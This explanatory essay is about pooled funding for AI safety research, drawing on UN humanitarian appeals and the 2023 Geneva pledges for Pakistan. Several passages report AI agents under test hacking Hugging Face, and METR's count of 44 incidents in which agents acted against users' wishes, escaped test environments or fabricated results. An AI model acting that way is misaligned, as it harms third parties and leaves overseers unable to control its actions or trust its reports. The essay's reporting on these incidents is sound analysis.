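# Pooled funding for AI safety research and incident response

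## How pooled funding works and why AI safety might need it

In pooled funding, several funders put money into one account, and a single decision process determines how it is spent. Governments and foundations use it for disaster relief, global health and research. A pooled fund usually has a needs assessment, which is an agreed and costed list of the work required, and a pledging conference, where funders publicly announce what they will give. Permanent funds usually also have replenishments, which repeat the pledging round at fixed intervals. The organisers of a standby fund collect money before an emergency so that they can release it within hours or days.

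AI safety has a few joint funds. The case for more rests on an old economic argument about goods that benefit people who did not pay for them. That argument fits some parts of AI safety much better than others.

### What counts as shared AI safety work

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines AI safety research as work on measures that reduce the risks of misuse and accidents arising from a system's own characteristics, such as dangerous capabilities or unreliable behaviour. This includes alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their makers intend, and evaluation tools, which test what a system can do and how it behaves. In incident response, which begins after a failure or an attack, investigators reconstruct what a system did and why, and engineers repair the damage and fix the flaw that allowed it.

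*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sorts the field into risk assessment, development, control and societal resilience. The 2025 edition had no separate heading for resilience. The editors added one, which includes incident response, because misuse and malfunctions kept growing despite efforts to prevent them.

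Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) finds these traits in open evaluation tools, safety protocols and incident response procedures. Once an institute publishes a test for dangerous cyber capabilities, for example, every developer can run it, including those that paid nothing. But the computing time and specialised researchers needed for such work are scarce, and a company or government can withhold a safety technique. It may well want to if the technique also makes its systems more capable. The description of AI safety as a public good therefore fits published results and shared tools much better than anything a developer keeps in-house.

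An investigation in the summer of 2026 illustrates both a reason to pool funding and a limit on what it can achieve. In July, AI agents being tested by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), a research organisation that studies the behaviour of AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days, then published its findings. METR took no payment from OpenAI, so METR and its backers carried the cost, while any developer running similar agents could read the findings for free. But the investigation was possible only because OpenAI granted access, and it did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process or planned repairs. In 2023, Ho and colleagues proposed an international AI Safety Project and named access to models as one of its main obstacles. A bigger fund would not remove that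 obstacle by itself.

There is plenty of such work to pay for. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which leading AI companies' agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped their test environments or fabricated results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review in-depth investigations of the worst incidents.

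### The free-rider problem and the conditional pledge

Suppose that each $1 of safety research is worth $0.30 to each of five funders. Together they get $1.50 for that dollar, a gain of $0.50. But a funder that pays the dollar itself gets only $0.30 back, so it loses $0.70 whatever the other four do. If all five reason this way, nobody pays, even though each would get $1.50 for its $1 if they all paid. This is the free-rider problem, which Silva, an economist at the Catholic University of Chile, traces to Paul Samuelson's 1954 work. Silva says it arises because each party ignores how its contribution benefits others.

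*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The provider may invest less in safety than would maximize the industry's profits, because it does not collect the whole gain, though the downstream firms generally invest more than that benchmark. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites spillovers and large upfront costs as grounds to "strongly suspect" an undersupply of exploratory safety work. Neither source measures the shortfall, so the evidence supports little more than a suspicion.

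The arithmetic also depends heavily on each funder gaining only $0.30 per dollar. If one funder gained $1.10 from each dollar, it would pay alone and the other four would benefit for free. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member a privileged group, and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might be such members in AI safety. A foundation that cares about everybody's safety also has reason to pay alone, because it counts the whole $1.50 rather than its own $0.30. Foundations still face a milder problem, since each would rather another foundation paid for the work they all value so that it can keep its own money for things that it alone would support. The free-rider case for pooling is therefore stronger for companies and governments than for the philanthropists who already fund the field.

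Some projects are useless unless they are fully funded. Suppose a secure testing facility costs $100m and would be worth $30m to each of five funders. No funder would pay for it alone, because it would spend $100m to gain $30m. Each could instead pledge $20m on condition that the pledges total $100m, with a refund if they fall short. If all five pledge, each pays $20m for something worth $30m. A funder that withdrew would save $20m but lose a facility worth $30m to it, so no funder gains by withdrawing.

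Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, worked out the general case. If the pledges add up exactly to the cost and no party pays more than the project is worth to it, the split is an equilibrium, meaning that no party can do better by changing its own pledge alone. Equal shares meet these conditions, and so does a split of $30m, $30m, $30m, $10m and nothing. The facility gets built in either case, but the split may be unfair, and somebody still has to propose one that the others will accept.

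It is also an equilibrium for nobody to pledge, because a single funder would then have to put up the entire $100m to change the outcome. Bagnoli and Lipman regard this failure as fragile. In their two-person example, the project costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each person. Neither has any reason to pledge more than 0.6, so a pledge below 0.4 can never be enough to fund the project, and each person does at least as well by pledging more. Once both rule out pledges below 0.4 or above 0.6 and allow for a small chance that the other gives unexpectedly, pledging nothing is no longer an equilibrium.

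That result assumes that everyone knows what the project is worth to everyone else. AI safety funders can hardly estimate what a set of evaluations is worth to themselves, let alone to a competitor. Bagnoli and Lipman show that a little uncertainty does not matter much. With more uncertainty, they expect each party to weigh its contribution against the chance that the project goes ahead without it, so contributions may fall short.

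Divisible work is even harder to fund, and most research is divisible, since funding 99 of 100 planned grants is still worthwhile. In Bagnoli and Lipman's example, two people can fund two streetlights. The first costs 1 and is worth 1 to each person. The second costs another 1.3 and is worth 0.7 to each. Both are worth building, but if they pledge the full 2.3, anyone contributing at least 1 can withdraw 1, still get the first light, and lose only the 0.7 from the second. Bagnoli and Lipman propose raising the money in successive rounds, one light at a time, and stopping when a round falls short. For AI safety, this suggests asking for distinct items with a minimum workable size, such as an incident team or a testing facility, rather than for "more alignment research" in general. The Global Fund's funding rounds raise the subject of matching and lead gifts, and experiments on these can test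 whether real donors respond to such offers.

### From a need to a dollar spent

Money passes through several stages between the list of needs and the finished work, and the total usually shrinks at each stage. The figures in this table are invented.

| Stage | Total | Why it is smaller than the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Needs assessment | $120m | |
| Request | $100m | The organisers drop work that nobody is ready to do |
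| Pledges | $80m | Funders offer less than the request |
| Signed agreements | $70m | One legislature refuses its approval |
| Payments | $60m | One instalment is late |
| Transfers to recipients | $50m | The board holds some money back |
| Spending on the work | $40m | Recipients pay overheads and have not finished |

Coverage, the money received divided by the money requested, is 60% here. The organisers could truthfully say that funders had pledged 80% of the request, while a critic could point out that only 40% of the request had reached the work.

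Donors can pay less than they pledge partly because a pledge is not legally binding. The World Bank, which holds the accounts of many international funds as trustee, defines a pledge in the glossary of its *Financial Intermediary Funds (FIFs)* as no more than a donor's expression of interest. The binding document is the later contribution agreement, which may itself need approval from the donor's authorities. Organisers can make pledges more formal by requiring them in writing. The *Pledging Form, High-Level Pledging Event for Humanitarian Crisis in Yemen*, issued through the Inter-Agency Standing Committee, stated that the conference would record only commitments written on the form.

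Some of the money further down the chain goes to overheads. According to the UN MPTF Office's *UN pooled funding key concepts and terms*, UN policy fixes indirect costs at 7% of programme costs for the UN's multi-donor funds. That would be about $3.3m of the $50m transferred in the table. Agencies have until 30 April to report their final spending for the previous year, so the last line of any such table is out of date.

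Inconsistent terms also cause errors. The UN office uses "commitment" to mean the amount a donor has signed to give, while the World Bank uses it to mean the amount a fund owes a recipient after approving a grant. Adding up the "commitments" of several funds may therefore combine money coming in with money going out.

Pooled funding can also lead to the same money being counted more than once. OCHA's *Who We are and What We Do as Financial Tracking Service (FTS)?* describes the UN's public record of humanitarian funding, to which donors, pooled funds and recipients all report. If a government gives $10m to a pooled fund, the fund grants it to an agency, and all three report it, adding up the reports gives $30m. UN staff check and reconcile the entries by hand before publishing them. A joint AI safety fund would create the same three entries whenever it passed a foundation's gift on to a research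 group.

### Pooled funds and coordinated calls

Funders can also act together without a common account. In a coordinated call, they issue one invitation for proposals, often with one panel of reviewers, and each funder pays its own grants. European research agencies call this a "virtual common pot" and call a pooled fund a "real common pot". Joining a real common pot is a bigger commitment. According to ERA-LEARN's *Distribution and monitoring of funds*, members have to accept the decisions of a joint body and may end up paying for researchers in other countries.

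Hünermund and Licht (2016), in *Joint programming in European science and technology policy*, illustrate the difference between a real and a virtual pot with four countries, A to D, which each contribute enough money for two grants. Six international teams apply, and every partner in a team needs one grant. With a real pot, the three best proposals win and use all eight grants. With a virtual pot, the best proposal uses up country B's budget because two of its partners are from B. The second-best proposal also includes a partner from B, so it fails even though other countries still have money. The third and fifth proposals are funded along with the best.

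Researchers can estimate the extra cost of a virtual pot because the gaps in funding let them compare funded firms with unfunded firms ranked close to them. In Eurostars, a programme of 33 countries for small and medium-sized firms, each job that a grant created cost 27% more than it would have under a real pot. Yet 80% of European joint programmes chose virtual pots. Governments worry about paying out more than their own researchers get back, and a common budget may require changes to national law. Pooling only part of the budget is a compromise. In a simulation by Hünermund and Licht, pooling a quarter of the Eurostars budget and allocating that share strictly by rank avoided a large part of the extra cost.

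The same mechanism applies to AI safety research wherever higher-ranked projects do more good, but the 27% figure is about jobs in small firms and does not carry over. AI safety funders also have restrictions. For example, a company may pay only for work on its own models, and a foundation may be unable to give to companies. These restrictions would likewise leave some projects unfunded while lower-ranked ones receive money.

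### How much of the money is additional?

Money is additional if it would not have gone to the same field without the pooled mechanism. If a new AI safety fund announces $100m, but its members took $60m of that out of grants they were already making in the field, the fund adds $40m.

Nobody can observe what members would otherwise have given, so their contributions have to be compared with a baseline instead. FP2030's *What's Included*, guidance from a family-planning partnership, asks donors to state their current annual spending and whether a commitment continues or adds to it. This approach would be inexpensive and easy to copy, but it relies on donors' own reports. Science Europe (2026), commenting on a proposed spending target for European research, warned that governments might relabel existing spending instead of finding new money. An AI company could likewise relabel part of its ordinary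 security budget as safety research.

Theory gives some reason to expect pooled funding to displace other giving. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) models a small transfer of wealth among people who already contribute to a public good. The total supply of the good stays the same because they adjust their gifts to offset the transfer. By that logic, a pool that only moves money among existing AI safety funders would not increase total funding. Any increase has to come from funders new to the field, or from existing funders who give more because others have committed to give too. Displacement can also happen after the pool is set up. Hünermund and Licht note that a common budget may tempt policymakers to cut their national funding and rely on their partners, and a baseline measured only in the year of the pledge would miss such a cut.

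In-kind contributions, such as computing time, model credits or staff, need the same test. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) compares two possible sources of computing power for safety research: services to customers and research on capabilities. Computing time from either source is additional, but time that a company takes from its own safety team is not, whatever its market price.

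### Who decides?

A funder can control a pool in five ways: writing the list of needs, holding board seats, earmarking its contribution, choosing the reviewers and paying the secretariat. Few funders give up all five, and fear of losing control can keep a donor from joining at all. CGIAR (a network of agricultural research centres) and the Health Effects Institute have both had to manage this problem.

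Whoever writes the list of needs decides much of what a pooled fund can support before any money arrives. The Singapore Consensus, for example, covers technical research and excludes AI policy research, so a fund that adopted it as its list would have no budget line for policy work, however its board voted. Its steering committee had 14 members, including academics from several countries, researchers from Chinese laboratories and universities, and one member from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Four of the seven people in the secretariat came from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The document is a research agenda without cost estimates, and whoever added them to turn it into a needs assessment would also influence what gets funded.

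Board members vote on each allocation. In the UN's pooled funds, for example, a steering committee approves the amount for every project. Funders can bypass these votes by earmarking, which means restricting their contribution to a chosen purpose, place or recipient. If the members of a $100m fund earmark $70m, the board decides how to spend only the remaining $30m. Unrestricted contributions are rare enough that the Global Compact on Refugees' *Multi-stakeholder Pledge* asks governments to give the UN refugee agency at least 30% of their yearly humanitarian support without earmarks, or half of it in flexible form.

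Reviewers matter most in a coordinated call, where each funder keeps its own account but promises to respect a common ranking. The reviewers produce that ranking, so they hold most of the power that the funders have given up. In a young field, many qualified reviewers will be colleagues or former employees of the applicants, and excluding all of them may leave nobody who can judge the work.

The secretariat screens applications, drafts the agenda and writes the summaries that busy board members read instead of the proposals. A funder that pays the secretariat's salaries can influence this work even without a vote, because the staff know it could end their jobs. METR refused OpenAI's money for the Hugging Face investigation to guard against the same pressure. A pooled fund can do so by paying its staff from the common account, under a budget that no single member can cut.

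## United Nations humanitarian appeals

Since the early 1990s, the UN has drawn up agreed lists of needs and asked many donors to pay for them. Each year, UN agencies and charities estimate how many people need help because of wars and disasters, decide how many they will try to assist, and publish the cost. Most donors still pay the agencies they choose, so the appeals are not a pooled fund. They give some idea of what donors and agencies can achieve with an agreed, costed list but no common account.

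### How the UN builds an appeal

During the Gulf War, UN agencies helping displaced people failed to coordinate and duplicated one another's work, according to OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office. The UN General Assembly responded in December 1991 by adopting resolution 46/182, *Strengthening of the coordination of humanitarian emergency assistance of the United Nations*. Under the resolution, a senior official called the emergency relief coordinator organises a joint needs assessment in consultation with the affected country's government and prepares a single appeal for all the UN organisations involved, with a first version due within a week. The resolution also provided for a $50m emergency fund, the forerunner of the Central Emergency Response Fund.

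The UN General Assembly wanted humanitarian contributions to be additional to development aid, not taken from it, but it set no baseline and assigned no one to check.

Today each country's appeal starts with a needs overview. Specialists in food, health, water, shelter and other sectors estimate how many people in each district need their kind of help. They combine these estimates using the Joint Intersectoral Analysis Framework, a shared method that rates each district's severity on a five-point scale: minimal, stress, severe, extreme and catastrophic. Broadly, people count as "in need" from the severe level upwards.

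To avoid counting anyone twice, the analysts take the largest sector figure in each district as the district's total. Suppose 60,000 people in a district need clean water, 40,000 need food and 30,000 need health care. The analysts record 60,000 people in need, which assumes that everyone short of food or health care is also short of water. If some of them have enough water, the true figure is higher. The total is also sensitive to errors in the largest estimate. If the water specialists overstate their figure by 10,000, the total rises by 10,000, but the same mistake by the food specialists changes nothing.

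The response plan covers fewer people than the needs overview, partly because agencies cannot reach everyone and partly because governments and others help some of those in need. Planners then estimate the cost by adding up the costs of individual projects or by multiplying the number of people by an average cost per person. In Sudan, for example, 33.7 million people needed help in 2026. The plan was to assist 20.4 million of them for $2.9bn, according to UA.News' *Sudan aid plan funded at 47%*. That is about $142 per person.

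OCHA adds the country plans to regional refugee plans and emergency "flash" appeals to produce a worldwide total. At its launch, OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025) counted 239 million people in need and sought $33bn to help 135 million of them. OCHA calculates coverage by comparing the request with the payments recorded in the Financial Tracking Service.

### A decade of requests and receipts

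Funding requests nearly quadrupled from $10.5bn in 2012 to $38.4bn in 2021, according to ALNAP, a network that studies humanitarian work. They rose for two more years and then fell, but the money received fell much faster. The figures below come from OCHA, including its *Humanitarian Funding Update October 2018* (2018), except those for 2022, which come from the *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2023* (2023).

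| Year | Requested | Received | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, to end of October | $25.2bn | $12.0bn | 47.5% |
| 2019 | $29.8bn | $18.5bn | 62.1% |
| 2020 | $38.5bn | $19.5bn | 50.6% |
| 2022 | $52.4bn | $30.3bn | 58% |
| 2024 | $49.4bn | $24.9bn | 50.4% |
| 2025 | $45.5bn | $16.0bn | 35.1% |
| 2026, to 21 April | $33.3bn | $6.8bn | 20.4% |

*Trends in Global Humanitarian Financing* (Frías Bouso, 2024) reports that donors met 45% of the UN's request in 2023. In most years before 2025, donors paid between about 45% and 62% of the request, whether it was $30bn or more than $50bn.

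These percentages depend on the date of the count. OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2025 Monthly Updates* (2025) put receipts for 2025 at $10.6bn at the end of October. The UN's humanitarian chief, Tom Fletcher, gave a figure of $12bn when the UN launched its next appeal in December. By April 2026, OCHA had recorded $16.0bn for 2025. Some of the increase was money paid in November and December, and some was late reporting. Comparing an unfinished year with a completed one therefore exaggerates the fall. ALNAP's *The funding story of 2025* avoids this by comparing each year's count in late November, and on that basis 2025 was heading for less than half the receipts of 2022.

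The UN initially sought $47.4bn for 2025, according to Devex's *Is a worldwide humanitarian crisis slowly starting to ease*. The United States then cut its contribution from $11bn in 2024, or 45% of the money received, to $2.5bn in 2025, or 21%, according to OCHA's *Under fire and under pressure*. Those figures imply that total receipts fell by about $12.5bn, and that the US cut accounted for roughly two-thirds of the fall.

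The UN requested $33bn for 2026 and gave immediate priority to $23bn of it, to help 87 million people. *Aid cuts erode humanitarian data as U.N. seeks $8B* (Heilprin, 2026) reported in October that the UN still needed more than $8bn to finance the last third of this priority plan. That implies donors had covered roughly $15bn, which is about 65% of the priority request but only 45% of the full one. Organisers can therefore report much higher coverage by measuring it against the priority request.

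OCHA published the 2026 appeal in early December 2025. Two large agencies have issued their own appeals ahead of the joint appeal for 2027. The World Food Programme is seeking just over $12bn to assist 91 million people, more people than the whole 2026 priority plan covered. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, is seeking $7.1bn, according to Arab News' *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 billion in 2027*. Agency appeals overlap with the joint one, so adding them together would count some needs twice.

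### Does an agreed list raise money?

These totals cannot prove whether the appeals raise additional money, but they give little support to the idea that documenting a larger need brings in more.

Receipts rose along with requests in 2022, when the amount requested grew by 37% and humanitarian giving of all kinds grew by 27%, to $46.9bn. However, the *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2023* attributes the response partly to donors' solidarity with Ukraine, and a war in Europe would probably have attracted money even without a joint needs assessment. In 2023, the gap between requests and receipts reached a record $33.6bn, and funding fell for the first time since 2010–2011, according to OCHA's *Inter-Agency Coordinated Appeals*. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of people in need fell by 5% while receipts fell by 36%. A more careful assessment would hardly have changed the US government's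 decision to cut funding.

Donors also give a great deal without any joint appeal. By the end of October 2025, OCHA had recorded $18.6bn of humanitarian funding, of which 43% went to work outside the appeals, up from 33% at the same point in 2018. Many of the agencies in the joint appeal have also raised their own money for decades. Much of the money counted towards the joint appeal would probably have reached them anyway.

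A joint list is easier to justify as a way to divide money sensibly than as a way to raise more, and dividing money is closer to what governments wanted in 1991. Without a joint list, several agencies may propose to feed the same town while none proposes to supply it with water. AI safety funders could benefit in the same way if they currently fund overlapping evaluations and leave other work undone. A forecast that publishing a $500m list will raise close to $500m deserves more scepticism.

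### Attention and severity

A joint list is useful mainly because donors don't divide money well by themselves. The best evidence that they don't comes from Eisensee and Strömberg's *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), a study of about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002.

The two economists wanted to know whether news coverage causes the US government to send relief. Simply comparing disasters that got more coverage with those that got less cannot answer this, because severe disasters attract both coverage and aid. So they used competing news, which changes how much coverage a disaster gets without changing how much help the victims need. An earthquake during the Olympics, for example, has to compete with the Games for airtime. As a more general measure, they recorded how many minutes the US television networks' evening news gave to its top three stories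 each day. When those stories took up more of the broadcast, less time remained for a distant flood.

"News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief" found that the United States was less likely to send relief when there was a lot of other news. It estimates that a disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of receiving US relief. US television networks also covered some types of disaster much more readily than others. A food shortage had to kill nearly 40,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption that killed one person.

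This is convincing evidence that attention affects relief, since it is hard to think of another way the Olympics could affect it. But the study covers a single donor in the age of network television, and it does not show whether more coverage increases total relief or only moves it from one disaster to another. If AI safety donors behave similarly, an incident like the Hugging Face attack would be a good time to ask for money, but the money might go to preventing a repeat rather than to a less visible problem that experts consider worse.

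Donor governments' interests also affect where aid goes. Fink and Redaelli found in *Determinants of International Emergency Aid* (2011) that donor governments favoured countries that were nearby, exported oil or had once been their colonies. They also found that donors gave more readily where others had given. This could help an organiser who secures a large early pledge, but it also concentrates money on crises that already attract donors.

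Neither study tests whether money follows the UN's own severity scale, but recent funding has been uneven. In late October 2026, donors had funded 47% of Sudan's plan. A month later, they had funded only 23% of Yemen's $2.16bn plan, according to Libnanews' *Yemen*, which uses figures from the Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid organisation. That is about $67 for each person the Sudan plan was meant to help and $42 for each person the Yemen plan was meant to help.

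Donors could reasonably doubt that money for Yemen would reach anyone, because the authorities in the north had detained aid workers and the UN had suspended its operations there. Yemen's low funding therefore doesn't show that donors simply forgot about it. Some of the obstacles were about access rather than money, as with METR's investigation at OpenAI. Two plans from one year are too few for a fair test, which would compare funding with severity across many countries and years while allowing for access.

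### Who sets the priorities

The agencies write most of the first draft. They supply the sector specialists who estimate needs, and they propose the activities and costs. In each country, a UN coordinator then works with the agency heads to decide which places and groups the plan will cover. The national government also has a say, since Resolution 46/182 makes aid subject to the affected country's consent. This is a problem when the government is a party to the war.

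Until recently, the global appeal was mostly the sum of these plans. Because money had run short, every country operation reviewed its existing plan from March 2025 to identify the people in the most urgent need, as OCHA's *Inter-Agency Coordinated Appeals* describes. The resulting "hyper-prioritised" list covered 114 million of about 181 million people, and $29bn of about $45bn. The 2026 appeal included a ranking from the start. Its priority group excluded 48 million of the people in the full plan and about $10bn of the cost.

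Donors still decide which parts of the plan are funded, because they can earmark their contributions. In Yemen, coverage was 23% overall but 16% for food security and 12% for emergency shelter. Earmarking is one likely reason for the difference, though donors' choice of agencies could also produce it, since most agencies specialise. When one donor supplies 45% of the money, as the United States did in 2024, its preferences can outweigh the coordinators' ranking of priorities.

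The coordinators have only a little money of their own to correct this. In October 2026 OCHA released $160m for 12 of the most underfunded crises, about 2% of what the priority plan still lacked, according to Global Issues' *‘Money alone won’t get us there’* (2026). The board of a heavily earmarked AI safety fund would also have little money to direct to underfunded work.

### Agencies that assess the need also receive the money

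An agency that finds more need can ask for more money and hire more people. Donors therefore have reason to distrust agencies' estimates of need, and they were not reassured when requests grew fourfold between 2012 and 2021.

Much of the growth has explanations other than padding. In 2022, the request rose from $41bn to $51.7bn within the year, which OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2023* attributes to the war in Ukraine, new plans for countries such as Haiti and Pakistan, and worsening conditions in several existing crises. The World Food Programme was also paying 44% more each month for food than before the pandemic, according to OCHA's *Section 1*, a chapter on global trends. Donors could check a war or a food price for themselves, but OCHA is explaining its own request, and none of this rules out some padding.

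In 2025, the agencies received 35% of the money they wanted for all their plans, yet reported reaching 65% of the people targeted in the country plans. These figures are poor evidence that the agencies overstated needs, and equally poor evidence that they succeeded, because they spread the money more thinly and people counted as "reached" may have received very little. In the Central African Republic, more than half of those who received assistance got only a third of what the agencies had planned to give them, and Sudanese refugees arriving in Uganda got 60% of a standard food ration.

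UNHCR requested $10.8bn in 2024 and received $5.3bn. For 2027 it is requesting $7.1bn, a third less, although the number of forcibly displaced people fell by only 4% between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Arab News quotes the agency as blaming "an exceptionally difficult funding environment". So the request partly reflects what UNHCR thinks it can raise. The same seems true of the joint appeal, which shrank by $14bn between the launches for 2025 and 2026. *UN humanitarian overview reveals millions of people at risk*, by the charity Concern Worldwide, attributes the harsher limits to funding cuts and says that needs were growing. On this view, the current requests understate the need, whereas the usual complaint is that requests overstate it. In either case, a donor cannot treat the total as a pure measure of need.

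One way to address the suspicion that needs are inflated is to have outsiders check the figures. ACAPS, a non-profit group that analyses crises but does not deliver aid, publishes its own severity ratings, and a committee of outside experts reviews findings of famine made under the main international food-security scale. These checks help, but outside analysts often have to rely on the aid agencies' own surveys.

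The ranking of needs is another reply, and a real concession, since it forced agencies to classify $16bn of their own 2025 request as lower priority. But the country operations did the ranking themselves, and it changes the incentive to overstate need rather than removing it. An agency gains by adding people to the list when donors might pay for everything on it, but if donors will pay only for the top, the agency gains by describing its people as worse off than the others. Ranking therefore makes independent checks on severity more important.

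Those checks are now getting weaker. Heilprin reports that funding cuts are eroding the information systems the UN uses to work out who needs help most. Donors need surveys to decide where to send food, though a donor with less money would understandably cut a survey before a food delivery. An AI safety needs assessment would have a similar weakness from the beginning, because many of the people able to cost the work are employed by the companies and research groups that would receive the money. Independent reviewers of their estimates would need to be paid from a budget that the applicants do not control and that does not grow with the amount requested.

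## Pledging conferences after disasters

UN appeals mostly pay for a year of food, shelter and medicine. Rebuilding houses, roads and canals takes far longer, and after a big disaster the affected government often seeks money for it at a pledging conference. Pakistan co-hosted one after its 2022 floods, and donors pledged more than it had asked for. Three years later it had received less than half of the pledged money. Much of what arrived was credit for importing oil or loans that the lenders had arranged before the conference.

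### Damage, loss and recovery need

Governments, agencies and donors used to assess the same disaster separately, with varying scope and rigour, and produce several cost estimates, according to GFDRR's *Post Disaster Needs Assessments Guidelines*. In 2008 the European Union, the World Bank and the UN's development agencies agreed to harmonise their methods. The affected country's government leads the shared assessment, called the Post-Disaster Needs Assessment, in partnership with the three institutions, according to the UN Development Programme's *Assessment Forms* (2026).

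The assessors estimate damage, economic loss and recovery need separately. Damage is the cost of replacing the buildings, roads and other physical assets the disaster destroyed. Economic loss is the income people and firms lose, and the extra costs they bear, until things are back to normal. Recovery need is the cost of restoring services and rebuilding, usually to a higher standard so that the next disaster does less harm.

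Suppose a flood washes away a bridge that would cost $10m to replace as it was. The damage is $10m. For two years lorries have to take a longer route, at an extra cost of $6m, which is the loss. Engineers recommend a higher bridge for $13m and a temporary ferry for $1m, so the need is $14m. Adding all three figures would count the bridge twice, and only the $14m is relevant to a donor deciding what to pay for.

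Pakistan's floods began in June 2022, killed more than 1,730 people and affected 33 million. The planning ministry led the assessment of damage and needs with support from the Asian Development Bank, the EU, UN agencies and the World Bank, according to UNDP's *Pakistan Floods 2022* (2022). The World Bank's *Pakistan flood damages and economic losses over USD 30 billion* (2022) puts damage at $14.9bn, losses at $15.2bn and recovery needs at over $16bn. The conference organisers put the need at $16.3bn.

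Damage and loss together come to $30.1bn, nearly twice the recovery need, and people tend to remember the larger figure. In 2025 a Pakistani newspaper still described $30bn as the damage "including reconstruction costs", which confuses the total with the recovery need. An organiser raising money after a serious AI incident could make the same mistake by quoting the total harm. Most of that harm might be lost business, which no repair fund would reimburse.

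As with the UN appeals, some of those who estimated the need also stood to receive the money. But loans weaken the incentive to exaggerate, because the government has to repay them.

### What donors announced in Geneva

Pakistan and the UN held the conference in Geneva on 9 January 2023. They wanted international donors to cover half of the $16.3bn, or about $8.2bn, and Pakistan to find the rest. UNDP's *Co-Chairs Summary International Conference on Climate Resilient Pakistan* (2023) puts the commitments at more than $9bn. Two days after the conference, the prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, put the total at $9.7bn. In August the economic affairs ministry told parliament that donors had pledged $10.95bn, as Ahmed (2023) reported in *Ministry submits details of Geneva pledges*.

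Most of the increase seems to come from one lender, the ADB. *90% Geneva pledges are loans, not aid* (Rana, 2023) reports that the finance minister, Ishaq Dar, counted $500m from the ADB in January. In the ministry's August list, the amount is nearly $1.56bn. ProPakistani, a Pakistani news site, reported that an ADB vice-president at the conference described a $557m emergency package the bank had already approved and offered to "reprioritize" up to $1bn more over three years. Those two amounts add up to the August figure, so the total probably grew by about $1bn because the list included money that the ADB was moving within its own lending.

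The ministry's list contains $10.33bn of loans, or 94% of the total, and $550m of grants. In January, Dar had put the loans at almost 90% without giving the terms, according to Dawn's *Almost 90pc of Geneva pledges are project loans, Dar reveals* (2023). He left a $1bn Saudi pledge out of his count of project loans because he did not yet know what form it would take.

A low-interest loan is a form of aid even though the borrower must repay it. Suppose a country borrows $100m for 20 years at 2% interest and repays the principal at the end, when it would otherwise have to pay 5%. It saves $3m a year, which is worth about $37m today at a 5% discount rate. The loan should therefore count as about $37m of aid, rather than $100m or nothing. Similarly, when an AI company sells computing time to safety researchers at a discount, only the discount is a contribution.

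Pakistan probably valued the loans more than this example suggests. Its foreign reserves had fallen to about $4.5bn, enough to pay for less than four weeks of imports, and few private lenders would have offered it good terms.

### Rebuilding the headline total

The table below removes other kinds of money from the $11bn, one at a time, to show how much new money for flood recovery Pakistan received. It uses the ministry's figures for August 2025, as reported by Rana (2025) in *No flood projects to tap $11b Geneva pledges*, and the lenders' earlier announcements.

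| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges | | $11.0bn |
| Take out credit for oil imports | $4.6bn | $6.4bn |
| Take out World Bank and ADB money that predates the conference or comes from existing lending | $3.5bn | $2.9bn |
| Take out pledges still unpaid in August 2025 | $2.2bn | $0.7bn |
| Take out loans | about $0.5bn | about $0.2bn |

The oil credit appears to consist of the Saudi $1bn and most of the $4.2bn pledged by the Islamic Development Bank, the largest pledge of the day. The ministry counts only $600m of the bank's pledge as project finance, and the remaining $3.6bn plus the Saudi money comes to exactly $4.6bn. The credit was important because it helped Pakistan keep buying fuel when it was very short of dollars, but it did not fund any reconstruction.

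*WB diverts $615m for flood-relief work* (Rana, 2023) describes the World Bank's pledge of about $2bn as "not new money". The bank had first announced the sum in September 2022. It approved $1.3bn of projects on 19 December, three weeks before the conference, and took the other $615m from existing projects that were running late. The bank's vice-president spoke openly about the $615m at the conference. The table also removes the whole ADB pledge, for the reasons given above.

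A large part of the pledges was not additional to what the development banks had already planned to lend. On the day of the conference, Pakistani minister Hina Rabbani Khar said that as far as she knew the commitments were "all additional", according to TRT World's *Pakistan gets pledges worth $9B to help recover after devastating floods*, but she was comparing them with the humanitarian relief that donors had already given. Nukta's *Geneva pledges 1.5 years later* describes most of the pledges as part of existing financing pipelines. If that is right, even the $2.9bn in the table is too high.

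The last line is the least certain. It counts all money from China, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) and the Islamic Development Bank as loans, and all money from the United States and the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments, as grants. Some of the Paris Club money was probably lent, which would make the true figure smaller. Official documents seen by ProPakistani (2025) put the grants received at only $21m out of $540m. That is hard to reconcile with the $70m the ministry says the United States had paid, unless the documents leave out grants that donors spent through their own contractors.

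This reconstruction may understate the lenders' contribution in two ways. The World Bank may have hurried its December approvals because a conference was coming, in which case the conference deserves some credit for them. The late-running projects might also have lost their money anyway. In August 2022 the bank had identified at least nine troubled projects in Pakistan that faced the cancellation of more than $730m in loans. If the diverted $615m would otherwise have lapsed, Pakistan gained by moving it.

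Pakistan's climate minister, Musadik Malik, is more critical. At the UN climate summit in November 2026, he complained that his country had paid for reconstruction with loans meant for health and education, according to Arab News' *Pakistan climate minister calls COP31 'theater,' criticizes reliance on loans*. He did not identify the loans or say how large they were. His complaint is plausible because some of the delayed World Bank projects involved water supply and higher education, but those sectors lost money only if the projects would eventually have spent it.

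### Why more than half went unpaid

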